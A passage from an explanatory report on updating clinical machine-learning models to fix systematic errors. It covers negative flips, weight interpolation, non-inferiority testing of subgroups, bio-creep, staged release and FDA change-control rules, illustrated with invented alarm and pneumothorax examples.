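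They also averaged the outputs of 16 networks for each version, old and new. This reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70% without a penalty, probably because averaging removes much of the random variation between training runs. But it requires 16 times as much computation for every image, and it is too late for a manufacturer whose old version is a single network.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, use a simpler method. They fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together, then take a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

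final weights = s × old weights + (1 − s) × new weights

The manufacturer can choose the share s after training and change it later without retraining, for instance if users complain about new errors. Training of the new model has to start from the old weights. Otherwise the old and new weights can be so far apart that their average performs badly.

Schumann and colleagues tested this on programs that sort short texts, such as questions from bank customers, into categories. On the bank questions, plain retraining had a negative flip rate of 3.0%. Fine-tuning from the old weights reduced it to 1.6%, and averaging reduced it to 0.8%. Accuracy with averaging was 85.5%, compared with 86.2% after plain retraining and 82.8% before the update.

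Averaging the old and new weights worked less well when the update had to teach the model a new category. In a test with news articles, it led to about as many new errors as plain retraining (3.6% and 3.5%). Accuracy on new categories also fell quickly towards zero once the old weights made up the larger share of the average. A correction for a kind of patient that the old model never learned to recognise could be lost in the same way.

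The table illustrates the difficulty with an invented example of the intensive-care alarm, which sounds above 0.6. Both patients are about to deteriorate. For a logistic regression, averaging the weights is the same as averaging each patient's logits.

| Share of the old weights | Untreated patient, whom the old version missed | Treated patient, whom the old version caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new version) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
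| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1 (old version) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

No share for the old weights gives both patients an alarm, because the untreated patient gets one only if the share is below about 0.35, and the treated patient only if it is above about 0.37.

The clinical method comes from Ötles and colleagues, who trained their models to keep pairs of patients in the right order. Their loss is

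α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (1 − compatibility)

where α is between 0 and 1, and a smooth curve replaces the yes-or-no count of correctly ordered pairs, because training needs to know which small changes would help. With α at 0.5, updates reversed 3.4% of the correctly ordered pairs instead of about 5%, and the AUROC changed by −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.030 to 0.011). Ötles and colleagues describe this as an improvement without a significant loss of AUROC, but the interval is wide enough to include a loss that would cancel a typical update's benefit.

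Siddappa and colleagues tried the same reward in their update with laboratory results. It helped the untested patients, but the gain in AUROC was about a third smaller than with plain retraining.

### The price of fewer new errors

A model that copied the old one perfectly would make no new errors and repair no old ones. The published results lie between that extreme and plain retraining. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Schumann and colleagues list the number of repaired errors in their main results, but it follows from the figures they give:

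errors repaired = old errors − errors after the update + new errors

The table applies this to five of their experiments, per 10,000 test cases. The first number in each cell is for plain retraining and the second for the version held close to the old model.

| Update | New errors | Errors repaired | Repairs lost per new error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 644 → 235 | 639 → 212 | 1.0 |
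| Twice as many photographs | 398 → 285 | 891 → 653 | 2.1 |
| More photographs and a larger network | 356 → 234 | 1,509 → 947 | 4.6 |
| More requests to a virtual assistant | 330 → 140 | 490 → 300 | 1.0 |
| More questions from bank customers | 300 → 80 | 640 → 350 | 1.3 |

(In the second and third rows, the old models differed slightly between the two versions, so those figures are approximate.)

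Every method that avoided new errors also lost at least about as many repairs. This follows from the formula unless the method also improves the model's overall accuracy. If two updates leave the same total number of errors, the one with 100 fewer new errors must also have 100 fewer repairs. "Fewer negative flips at the same accuracy" therefore means that some people are spared a new error while an equal number are left with an old one.

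The trade-off was worst for the update with the most potential for improvement, which used more photographs and a larger network. There, the penalty prevented 122 new errors but left 562 old ones that would otherwise have been corrected. The penalty would be worthwhile only if a new error did more than 4.6 times as much harm as an old one left in place. That is conceivable when staff have learned to work around the old errors and would not expect the new ones. But a manufacturer correcting a systematic error retrains the algorithm to fix old errors, and those left uncorrected may all affect the group that the old version already served badly.

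These are mostly photographs and short texts with many categories, so the exact rates won't apply to an alarm. The formula still applies because it uses only counts of cases.

### When to withdraw the function

When every available correction creates too many new errors, the manufacturer can withdraw the function, either for everyone or only for the patients it serves badly. To decide whether to withdraw it, the manufacturer has to compare the corrected version with care that doesn't use the function, as well as with the old version.

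In an invented example, 100 patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, and 30 of them are untreated. The old alarm catches 12 of the untreated patients. The nurses rely on it, so they notice only three of the other 18. Without an alarm, they would watch more closely and notice 60% of patients. A corrected alarm catches 20 of the untreated patients, and the nurses notice two of the other ten. But it misses ten treated patients whom the old alarm caught, and the nurses notice only two of those.

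| Option | Untreated patients noticed in time (of 30) | Treated patients noticed in time (of 70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old alarm | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Install the correction | 22 | 60 | 82 |
| Withdraw the alarm for untreated patients | 18 | 68 | 86 |
| Withdraw the alarm for everyone | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Withdrawing the alarm for untreated patients gives the best total here, even though it was right about 12 of them, because the nurses had become less watchful when it was silent. The result depends heavily on the number of new errors. If the correction missed only two treated patients instead of ten, and the nurses noticed neither, its total would be 88 and it would be the best choice. Partial withdrawal also requires knowing which patients are untreated. Otherwise, the alarm can only be withdrawn for everyone, which is by far the worst option in this example.

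Withdrawing the function is therefore most likely to be safer when staff can do the task well without it and when its errors falsely reassure them. Withdrawal also makes sense when the manufacturer has too few patients from the affected group to tell whether a correction works. There is less reason to withdraw a device that has replaced a skill, since staff who have relied on it for years may miss patients they would have noticed before it arrived. But switching a function off is usually quicker than retraining and testing a model, so a manufacturer can withdraw the function while working on the correction.

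## How can a manufacturer test whether a correction has caused new errors?

A manufacturer can look for new errors by running the old and new versions of its algorithm on data from the same patients, excluding anyone whose data it used to develop the correction. It then counts, for each subgroup, how many errors the new version fixes and how many it introduces. The harder parts are deciding in advance what counts as passing the test, finding enough patients in the smaller subgroups, and noticing harm to a group that nobody thought to list.

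### A plan written before the test

If the manufacturer sees the results before it chooses the subgroups and limits, it can easily pick ones that make the new version look safe. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe a release procedure that prevents this. Adapted to the intensive-care alarm, it has five steps:

1. Keep an exact copy of the old version, including its weights, its threshold and the program that prepares its data.
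2. Write down the subgroups, the measure for each (such as sensitivity) and the margin, which is the largest loss the manufacturer will accept.
3. Develop the correction on one set of patients, then freeze it.
4. Run both versions on a second set of patients.
5. Release the new version only if it passes in every subgroup. Otherwise, keep the old version and end the attempt.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose accepting an update if it is better on at least one measure and non-inferior on the rest, meaning worse than the old version by no more than a set margin. Choosing the margin is partly a medical judgement. With a margin of zero, a version exactly as good as the old one would almost never pass, because no test can rule out a tiny loss.

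One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a blocked large artery. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 89%. With a margin of 5 points for each, an update with 84% sensitivity and 93% specificity would be acceptable, but one with 80% and 95% would not, because its sensitivity is 7 points lower. A correction has to improve the measure for the patients whom the systematic error affected.

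The fifth step treats the old version as the safe choice because keeping it adds no new errors. This suits a routine upgrade better than a correction, where the old version has a known error. If the correction fails the test, the manufacturer still has to decide whether to keep the old version as it is, add a rule outside the model, or withdraw the function.

### Errors fixed and errors introduced

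The table shows a hypothetical test of a corrected alarm on 10,000 patients. The old version has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the earlier examples.

| Patients | Number | Old version right | Errors fixed | New errors | New version right | Change | Lower limit of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, deteriorating | 300 | 120 | 90 | 10 | 200 | +26.7 points | +21.8 |
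| Treated, deteriorating | 700 | 680 | 7 | 35 | 652 | −4.0 points | −5.5 |
| Stable | 9,000 | 8,100 | 220 | 200 | 8,120 | +0.2 points | −0.2 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 85.2%, and specificity rises slightly. But if the plan allows a loss of at most 5 points in any subgroup, the new version fails, because the true loss for treated patients could be more than 5 points.

The lower limit allows for chance. With N patients in a subgroup, the change is (fixed − new) / N, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one test to another, is about

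√(fixed + new − (fixed − new)² / N) / N

For treated patients this is 0.91 points. The lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the measured change, and the true change should lie below such a limit in only about 5% of tests.

A manufacturer can compare the two versions much more precisely by testing both on the same patients. If each version is correct for 80% of patients and the manufacturer tests them on separate groups of 500, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. If it tests both on the same 500 patients and they disagree on 5% of them, the standard error is 1.0 point. Separate groups would need to be more than six times as large to match that precision.

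For stable patients, the correction causes 200 new false alarms, which the net gain of 20 doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't protect against such negative flips, so the plan may need a separate limit on them.

### Grading the new errors by harm

Counting errors doesn't show how harmful they are. Some missed patients, for example, would come to no harm because a nurse is already at the bedside. Clinicians should therefore review the records of patients whose results changed and grade the harm each error could cause. They should grade both the fixed errors and the new ones without knowing which version of the algorithm made them, so that their opinion of the correction doesn't affect the grades. Two clinicians can grade each case separately and then resolve any disagreements.

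In the invented test, the new version misses 45 patients whom the old one caught and catches 97 whom the old one missed. The grades might look like this:

| Likely result of a silent alarm | Newly missed | No longer missed |
|---|---|---|
| None, because staff would have noticed | 20 | 70 |
| Delayed treatment | 13 | 24 |
| Death or permanent injury | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 97 |

The correction fixes more than twice as many misses as it causes, but it adds 12 severe misses and removes only three. A manufacturer that looked only at the totals would have released it. The plan should therefore set a limit on new severe errors before anyone sees the grades.

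Reviewers may know how each patient's stay ended, which can bias their grading by making a danger seem more obvious than it was at the time.

### Why "no significant harm found" is not evidence of safety

Suppose the manufacturer had tested only 70 treated patients and found four new errors and one fixed error. Accuracy among these patients would fall by 4.3 percentage points, but the data would be compatible with a change between −9.5 and +0.9 points. Because that range includes zero, the loss would not be statistically significant in a standard test. With 700 treated patients and nearly the same average loss, the range is −5.5 to −2.5 points, so the harm is clear. If a manufacturer releases every update that shows no statistically significant harm, it can therefore make a harmful update more likely to pass by testing fewer patients.

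A non-inferiority test removes this advantage. The correction passes only if the whole range excludes a loss larger than the permitted one, so it fails if the test includes too few patients, because the range is then too wide.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 512 cases per subgroup. One subgroup's average score fell by 0.022, more than the permitted loss of 0.020, and all the other subgroups improved. The table shows how often each rule would have released this update in 20,000 trials.

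| Release rule | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless a test detects too large a loss | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release if the measured loss is within the limit | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Release only if every subgroup passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Adding subgroups makes the rule in the first row less likely to detect harm. To limit false findings, the rule divides the permitted 5% error among all the tests, so with 32 subgroups each test needs much stronger evidence to count as a finding of harm. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need this division, because a harmful update can pass overall only if it passes in the subgroup it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other subgroups there are.

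Few clinicians would notice the loss behind the 99.7% figure, because it exceeded the limit by only 0.002. But the rule can also allow the release of an update that does much more harm. In another of their calculations, the true loss is 20 points, the permitted loss is 5, and the standard error is 10. The "no harm detected" rule would release this update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

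### How many patients the test needs

The price of a non-inferiority test is that good updates also fail if there are too few patients. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases, n, that is enough in each subgroup:

n = W² / (2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

K is the number of subgroups, α is the permitted chance of releasing a harmful version, and β is the permitted chance of rejecting a good one. γ is the distance between the true change and the permitted limit. If the margin is 5 points and the new version is exactly as good as the old one, γ is 0.05. W is the width of the range of possible results for one patient. The new version can do worse (−1), the same (0) or better (+1), so W is 2.

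With 10 subgroups, 5% error and 80% power (the chance that a good version passes), α is 0.05 and β is 0.2:

n = 4 / 0.005 × (√ln 20 + √ln 50)² = 800 × (1.731 + 1.978)² ≈ 11,000

The distance from the limit affects this number far more than the number of subgroups does.

| Subgroups | Distance from the limit | Cases needed in each subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 7,200 |
| 10 | 5 points | 11,000 |
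| 32 | 5 points | 12,700 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 44,000 |
| 10 | 10 points | 2,800 |

The formula is conservative because it uses only the range of possible results, not how often each occurs, so it has to hold even if the two versions disagree about every patient. Real versions agree about most patients, and each agreement contributes a difference of zero. If they disagree about 5% of a subgroup, an approximation based on the normal distribution gives a requirement of about 270 cases instead of 11,000. But that approximation is not guaranteed to hold, and with only about 14 disagreements among the 270 cases, it could be quite inaccurate.

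Either number of patients may be hard to find in a rare group. In the invented test, untreated patients who deteriorate make up 3% of all patients. Finding 11,000 of them would take the records of about 367,000 intensive-care patients, and finding 270 would take about 9,000. If the group is narrowed further to a rare age or diagnosis, a whole country may not have enough patients.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem in their own experiment. They retrained small networks that recognise handwritten digits, tested them with only 35 to 37 images of each digit, and permitted a loss of 3 points. With 36 images, their method puts the lower limit about 41 points below the measured change, so no realistic update could pass. All of the updates failed, including some that raised average accuracy.

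A manufacturer in this position can collect records from more hospitals or ask clinicians whether a wider margin is defensible. It can also choose a correction that doesn't change the rare group's results, such as a rule that applies only to other patients. It shouldn't merge the rare group into a larger one just to pass the test, because the larger group's average could hide harm to the rare group.

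### Choosing and judging with the same data

A manufacturer usually tries many versions of a correction, and some look good by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate versions, all slightly more harmful than the limit allowed. When each candidate was tested at the usual 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates, so that each was tested at 0.05%, reduced this to 3.0%. The manufacturer can also use separate data to choose one candidate, then test only that one.

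Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied the problem using real records, on tasks that included 12 related to health, such as predicting death in intensive care. In each trial, a program picked the best of 173 candidate updates, most of which changed the threshold or mixed several models. The simplest rule was to accept the winner if it beat the old model on the data used to choose it. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the old model on patients whose data had been set aside. In the health tasks, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements.

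BRIDGE, a stricter rule, divides the data into three parts. It chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, rotating the parts so that each is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a conservative estimate of the gain exceeds a small margin. None of the 1,199 updates it accepted in the health tasks was a false improvement.

This result is tentative because all the simple rule's false improvements came from two American health surveys, and the difference between the rules across the six data sources was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Setting some patients aside for a single final test also gave no false improvements in the health tasks, but it accepted fewer updates than BRIDGE (41 to 46 per 100 trials, compared with 50).

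A real gain can also have a large side effect. Sunaryono counted one more detected patient as worth four false alarms. By that measure the accepted updates were improvements, but they raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. Few wards could handle four times as many alerts. BRIDGE also tests only one overall measure at a time, so an update that harms a subgroup could pass.

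Across all five datasets in the paper, 38% to 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points. A tiny improvement on the data used to develop a correction is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has really improved.

### Slow decline over many updates

Non-inferiority tests allow small losses, which can add up over successive updates. If an alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is 2 points, and every update lowers sensitivity by 1 point, each new version can pass when compared with the one before it. After ten updates, the sensitivity is 80%. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A series of drugs, each judged not much worse than the last, can end with one that barely works.

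Feng and colleagues applied the idea to medical algorithms. Comparing each update with the latest approved version allows the decline just described. Comparing it with the first approved version prevents that decline but does not protect later gains. If the alarm has improved from 90% to 95%, an update that lowers it to 89% is still within 2 points of the original. A manufacturer could require each update to pass against both the original and the best version so far, but this would also reject more good updates.

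Chance adds to the decline, because a test that wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable updates will approve at least one out of 20 about 64% of the time. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited errors over the whole series of updates controlled it without rejecting many more beneficial updates.

Those rules assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit errors when the patients change over time.

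Reusing the same patients after a failed test causes another problem, because the developers know which patients the new version got wrong and can adjust it until it passes on those patients without improving it for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each repair after a failure as a new attempt, which needs new patients or a schedule of repeated tests fixed beforehand. New patients are expensive, especially for frequent small updates. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, that aimed to develop a way of approving updates with one reusable test set. Until a manufacturer has such a method, it can reduce the problem by telling its developers only whether a version passed.

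### When the test patients change as well

A manufacturer that collects new test patients for each update has two moving parts. If the score rises, the model may have improved or the new patients may be easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two. All are scientists at the FDA, and they define three measures:

- Learning is the new version's score on the new patients minus the old version's score on the same patients.
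- Potential is the old version's score on the old patients minus its score on the new ones. It shows how much harder the new patients are for the old version.
- Retention is the new version's average score on all earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

The table shows all three applied to the AUROC of the pneumothorax detector that Wu and colleagues moved from Beth Israel to the NIH, an example of why each matters.

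| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | New version at the NIH minus old version at the NIH: 0.850 − 0.782 | 0.068 |
| Potential | Old version at Beth Israel minus old version at the NIH: 0.878 − 0.782 | 0.096 |
| Retention | New version at Beth Israel | 0.610 |

A manufacturer that tested each version only on that version's latest patients would report a fall from 0.878 to 0.850, which equals learning minus potential and looks minor. Measuring retention shows that performance collapsed at the original hospital.

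Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on chest X-ray models that they updated four times as the mix of patients changed, repeating each experiment 25 times. When the mix changed gradually, the models adapted and retention stayed fairly stable. When the researchers froze all but the network's last layer, retention again stayed stable, but the models adapted too little and their performance on current patients declined.

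Retention is useful only when compared with the old version's score on the same patients. A value of 0.76 would be alarming if the old version had scored 0.88, but reassuring if it had scored 0.75. Because retention is an average, it can hide harm to a subgroup, so the manufacturer should also calculate it for each subgroup.

### Auditing the gap between groups

If a correction is meant to treat two groups more equally, the manufacturer may want to show that the gap between them has narrowed. A narrower gap is harder to establish than a change within one group. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) examined how often audits of such gaps reach the right conclusion. They ran simulations in which they knew the true change or could closely estimate it. Each audit compared the updated model with the original on the same new cases.

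In one setting, 2,000 audits measured the gap in sensitivity, each over ten periods of 1,250 cases. Two common ways of calculating a 95% confidence interval were compared on the same data. An audit was conclusive if the interval showed that the gap had shrunk by more than half a point, grown by more than half a point, or changed by less than that.

| Type of interval | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive audits |
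|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave many more conclusive results, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile interval. In 13 of the audits with wrong results, it indicated that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't. Most audits were inconclusive with either method, even though each audit used 12,500 cases.

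An audit can underestimate how much an update has widened the gap in sensitivity between two groups, because the gap is measured as an absolute difference. Even if the groups have exactly the same sensitivity, chance will make one look better in almost every sample, so the measured gap will be above zero. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, the original model has no gap and the update creates one of 5 percentage points. With 500 patients in one group and 2,000 in the other, an audit would find an increase of only about 3 points on average, because chance inflates the original model's gap more than the updated model's. Averaging over more periods doesn't remove this bias.

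A correction can narrow the gap between two groups without benefiting either. For example, if sensitivity falls from 90% to 82% in one group and stays at 80% in the other, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. The manufacturer should therefore report the change in each group as well as the change in the gap.

### Groups that nobody listed

All these tests check only the subgroups in the plan, which is their main limit. Siddappa and colleagues found harm to patients without laboratory results. A plan that lists age, sex and hospital could miss this harm, because those patients are spread over every age, sex and hospital. Adding subgroups helps, but nobody can list every combination, and each addition makes it harder for a good version to pass.

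The manufacturer can search for unlisted groups by examining the new errors. In the invented test, the corrected alarm newly misses 35 of 700 treated patients, or 5%. A program could compare these 35 with the other patients on every recorded variable, including those not given to the model, such as the ward, the monitor's make or the patient's other drugs. It might find that 21 of the 35 were taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, although only 140 of the 700 were. The rate of new misses would be 15% for patients on beta blockers and 2.5% for the others.

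Such a finding could be due to chance. If the program checks 200 possible groups, about ten will look unusual at the 5% level even when there is no real effect. The manufacturer has to confirm the pattern in other patients and compare it with the new errors that retraining without the correction causes. If the pattern holds, the manufacturer adds the group to the plan for the next version.

Labelling often limits this search, because a clinician has to diagnose each patient. One shortcut, which Sunaryono mentions as earlier work, is to label only the patients about whom the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree about 4% of 50,000 unlabelled records, clinicians need to review only 2,000. The shortcut misses no new errors in those records, because the versions disagree wherever the correction has caused one. But it can't reveal errors that both versions make or groups that are missing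 from the records.

### Release in stages

Stored records also can't show whether the new version works with a hospital's live data. A manufacturer can check this by running the new version silently while staff see only the old version's alarms. This can reveal that a laboratory reports in different units, that results arrive too late to use, or that the new version would double the number of alarms.

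Treatment prompted by the old version's alarm can make the new version look better than it is. If the treatment prevents a patient from deteriorating, the records list that patient as stable, and the new version appears to have been right not to sound an alarm. Clinicians should therefore review every case in which only the old version sounded an alarm, whatever happened to the patient afterwards.

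The next step is to let staff at a few wards or hospitals use the new version, which first shows how they respond to it. Choosing these sites at random makes the comparison with sites still using the old version fairer. But a small trial can't rule out rare harm. If 500 patients are treated without a serious new error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000.

Hospitals need to keep monitoring the corrected algorithm after full release. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories have long used to distinguish normal variation from a real change. Outcomes such as death may take months to appear, so a hospital can also chart data it has immediately, such as the model's inputs or the number of alarms.

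A cumulative sum chart adds up small deviations. Suppose a group of hospitals expects 170 alarms a week from 1,000 patients. Each week, the chart adds the number of alarms above 176, a threshold that allows for a little normal variation, and it signals a problem when the total passes 60. Weekly counts of 188, 191, 186, 190 and 189 bring the total to 12, 27, 37, 51 and 64, so the chart signals in the fifth week. None of these counts would look unusual by itself, because chance alone could produce counts up to about 205.

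To find out whether the correction caused a possible problem detected after release, the manufacturer can keep the old version running silently and compare the two versions. If both produce more alarms than before, the patients or the equipment have probably changed, but if only the new one does, the correction is the likelier cause.

The manufacturer should decide before release what would make it return to the old version and who can order the switch. A hospital that has adjusted its threshold or paging rules to the new scores also has to restore its old settings, or the old version will trigger alarms at the wrong scores. Staff need to know about the switch immediately because it brings back the original systematic error. If that error is too dangerous to accept even for a few weeks, the hospital needs a different fallback, such as checking the affected patients manually or turning off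 the alarm for them.

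## What do regulators require before a corrected model reaches patients?

A correction that passes the manufacturer's own tests may still need a regulator's permission. The manufacturer also has duties as soon as it learns of the error. These requirements differ by country.

Suppose a company sells a program that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A hospital complains that the program misses the condition in patients who don't yet have a chest drain. The company confirms this, retrains the model with more X-rays of untreated patients, and compares the old and new versions on 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax (the figures are invented).

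| Patients | Number | Found by the old version | Errors fixed | New errors | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 600 | 588 | 6 | 24 | 570 |
| Without a drain | 400 | 240 | 86 | 6 | 320 |
| All | 1,000 | 828 | 92 | 30 | 890 |

The correction raises sensitivity for untreated patients from 60% to 80%, but the corrected program misses 30 patients whom the old version found. Where the company sells the program determines whether anyone outside the company has to look at those 30 cases before release.

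### Reporting the error in the United States

An American manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. If protecting the public requires urgent action, the manufacturer has five working days.

A malfunction here is a failure of the device to meet its specifications or work as intended. This definition fits learned models badly, because a detector with an advertised sensitivity of 83% is expected to miss 17 of every 100 patients who have the condition, so a single missed patient doesn't indicate a malfunction. The fault is visible only in a pattern across many patients, and one hospital may see too few untreated patients to notice it.

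The manufacturer must also investigate and correct the fault. In its July 2025 clearance letter for MammoScreen 4, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the FDA reminded the manufacturer, Therapixel, that it must review, approve and document every design change, whether or not the change needs the agency's permission (the consultancy Innolitics has republished the letter). In February 2026 an international standard for quality management, ISO 13485, replaced most of the detailed American rules on this. Under both the old rules and the standard, a manufacturer has to check that a corrective action doesn't harm the device's safety or performance. This is the closest American law comes to requiring manufacturers to look for side effects, but it doesn't specify how.

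The manufacturer must also report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it, if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. For other corrections, it only has to keep a record of why it didn't report them. The report notifies the FDA that a correction is under way, but doesn't let the agency examine the new model first.

The company can warn hospitals straight away that the detector often misses patients without a drain. None of these duties requires it to wait for a new version first.

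### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. Lower-risk devices of a new kind can take a third route, called De Novo.

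The manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. For a device with premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs the FDA's agreement. Both rules cover improvements as well as harms. The retrained detector would find a third more of the untreated patients, which is almost certainly a significant effect, and its 30 new misses are another reason for the company to submit it.

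Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer usually doesn't need a new 510(k) for a change made solely to return the device to the specification of its most recently cleared version. Suppose a faulty update had turned images from one make of scanner upside down before the model analysed them. Turning them the right way up would restore the cleared device, because the model's weights would be unchanged.

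A retrained model rarely fits the exception, partly because the old version may already have met its specification. If the company promised only an overall sensitivity of at least 80%, the old version met that target with 82.8%, even though it missed 40% of untreated patients, so there is nothing to restore. If the company also promised 80% for untreated patients, the old version fell short and the new one just meets the target. A company that specifies performance for each group therefore has a better case for calling a later correction a restoration.

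The word "solely" is the other obstacle, because the two versions of the detector disagree about 122 of the 1,000 patients. The company would have to argue that a model with different weights and different answers is the cleared device again because it meets the same targets. Its argument would be stronger if it had left the model alone and corrected a fault in the program that prepares the images.

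The manufacturer makes this judgement itself and keeps its reasoning on file, so the FDA may not see it until an inspection. This may be one reason the FDA's public files so rarely show that anyone has retrained a device.

### Changes agreed in advance

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main American law on medical devices. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

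The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same three parts.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Example for the pneumothorax detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance expected after each | Retrain on X-rays from newly added hospitals |
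| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand | Sensitivity may not fall by more than 2 points in any listed group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Retraining could harm patients with a drain, so test them separately |

The impact assessment is the natural place to consider side effects, because the manufacturer must describe what could go wrong before it has results to defend.

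The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission, and the FDA has to accept every change in it. The FDA recommends test data from patients who resemble those the device is for, mostly from hospitals that supplied no training data. The characteristics it lists to consider are race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex, age and "others, as appropriate". Chest drains aren't named, so the company would have to identify them as a relevant characteristic under "others".

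If a change to the model appears in the description, and the manufacturer has followed the protocol and met its pass marks, the manufacturer can release the new version and document what it did. If the change is in the description but the model fails a test, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. If the change isn't in the description, the ordinary rules on changes apply. The guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

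The FDA stressed when it announced the 2024 edition that the guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow that plan. If it releases a significant change that departs from the plan without permission, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or have the product seized. The manufacturer can skip a planned change or send the FDA a new submission instead.

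Section 515C also offers some protection against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues studied. When a manufacturer seeks a new 510(k) by comparison with a device that has a plan, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan, so a series of small losses can't lower the standard unnoticed. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version through a new submission, that version can serve as the comparison for the next device.

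The FDA also recommends telling users that a device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. The instructions should describe each update and the device's current performance, perhaps with a version history. Reading these instructions would help staff who had learned where the old version tended to fail.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

A manufacturer writes its plan before the device goes on sale, when it doesn't yet know which systematic errors will appear, so whether the plan covers a later correction can depend on luck. If the detector's plan allows retraining on X-rays from new hospitals, the manufacturer could collect X-rays of untreated patients there under the plan. But the plan wouldn't cover relabeling old X-rays, adding a new input or removing the drain's direction from the internal signals.

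The FDA asks companies to specify the changes they plan to make because it has to judge whether each one is safe. A plan to "correct any systematic error found after release" wouldn't work, because the FDA can't judge a correction without knowing the error's cause and the data and method that would be used to fix it.

Even when the description covers a correction, the tests in the protocol may not suit it. If the protocol checks only overall sensitivity, the retrained detector passes easily, with a gain of 6.2 points. Nobody has to check whether it now works for untreated patients, or how sensitivity changed for those with a drain. If the protocol instead allows a loss of at most 2 points in either group, the detector fails, because sensitivity for patients with a drain falls by 3 points. The company can't release it under the plan, despite the overall gain.

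In slides about section 515C, the FDA explains that a plan may describe changes "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". This condition stops a company from selling an unsafe device on the promise of repairing it later. But a company that says its detector needs a correction to be safe for untreated patients implies that the device may no longer meet it. The condition concerns what a plan may contain, so it doesn't plainly forbid a manufacturer from using an existing plan to correct an error found later. The FDA invites manufacturers to ask its reviewers whether a proposed change fits their plan, and a company in this position would be wise to ask.

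A manufacturer's plan is more likely to cover a future correction if it describes kinds of error instead of particular errors. For example, the plan could say that if sensitivity in any listed group falls below 75%, the company will add at least 2,000 records from that group, retrain the model, and test every group separately. The FDA would then know the trigger, the method and the pass marks. The plan wouldn't cover errors in groups it didn't list.

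### One plan and its pass marks

The public summary of MammoScreen 4 describes a plan that the FDA has accepted. Therapixel writes that it will improve the algorithm under this plan, but the plan lists only two changes. The first adds support for mammograms from GE scanners without retraining. The second uses retraining to add support for another new make of scanner, and can also cover GE scanners if the first change fails its test.

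The company has to show that the program does nearly as well on the new images as on those from Hologic's scanners. For most comparisons, this is a non-inferiority test in which the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC must exclude a loss of more than 0.02 ("LB 95% CI diff ≥ -0.02"). A retrained version must also meet minimum values for the lower confidence limit of the AUROC itself.

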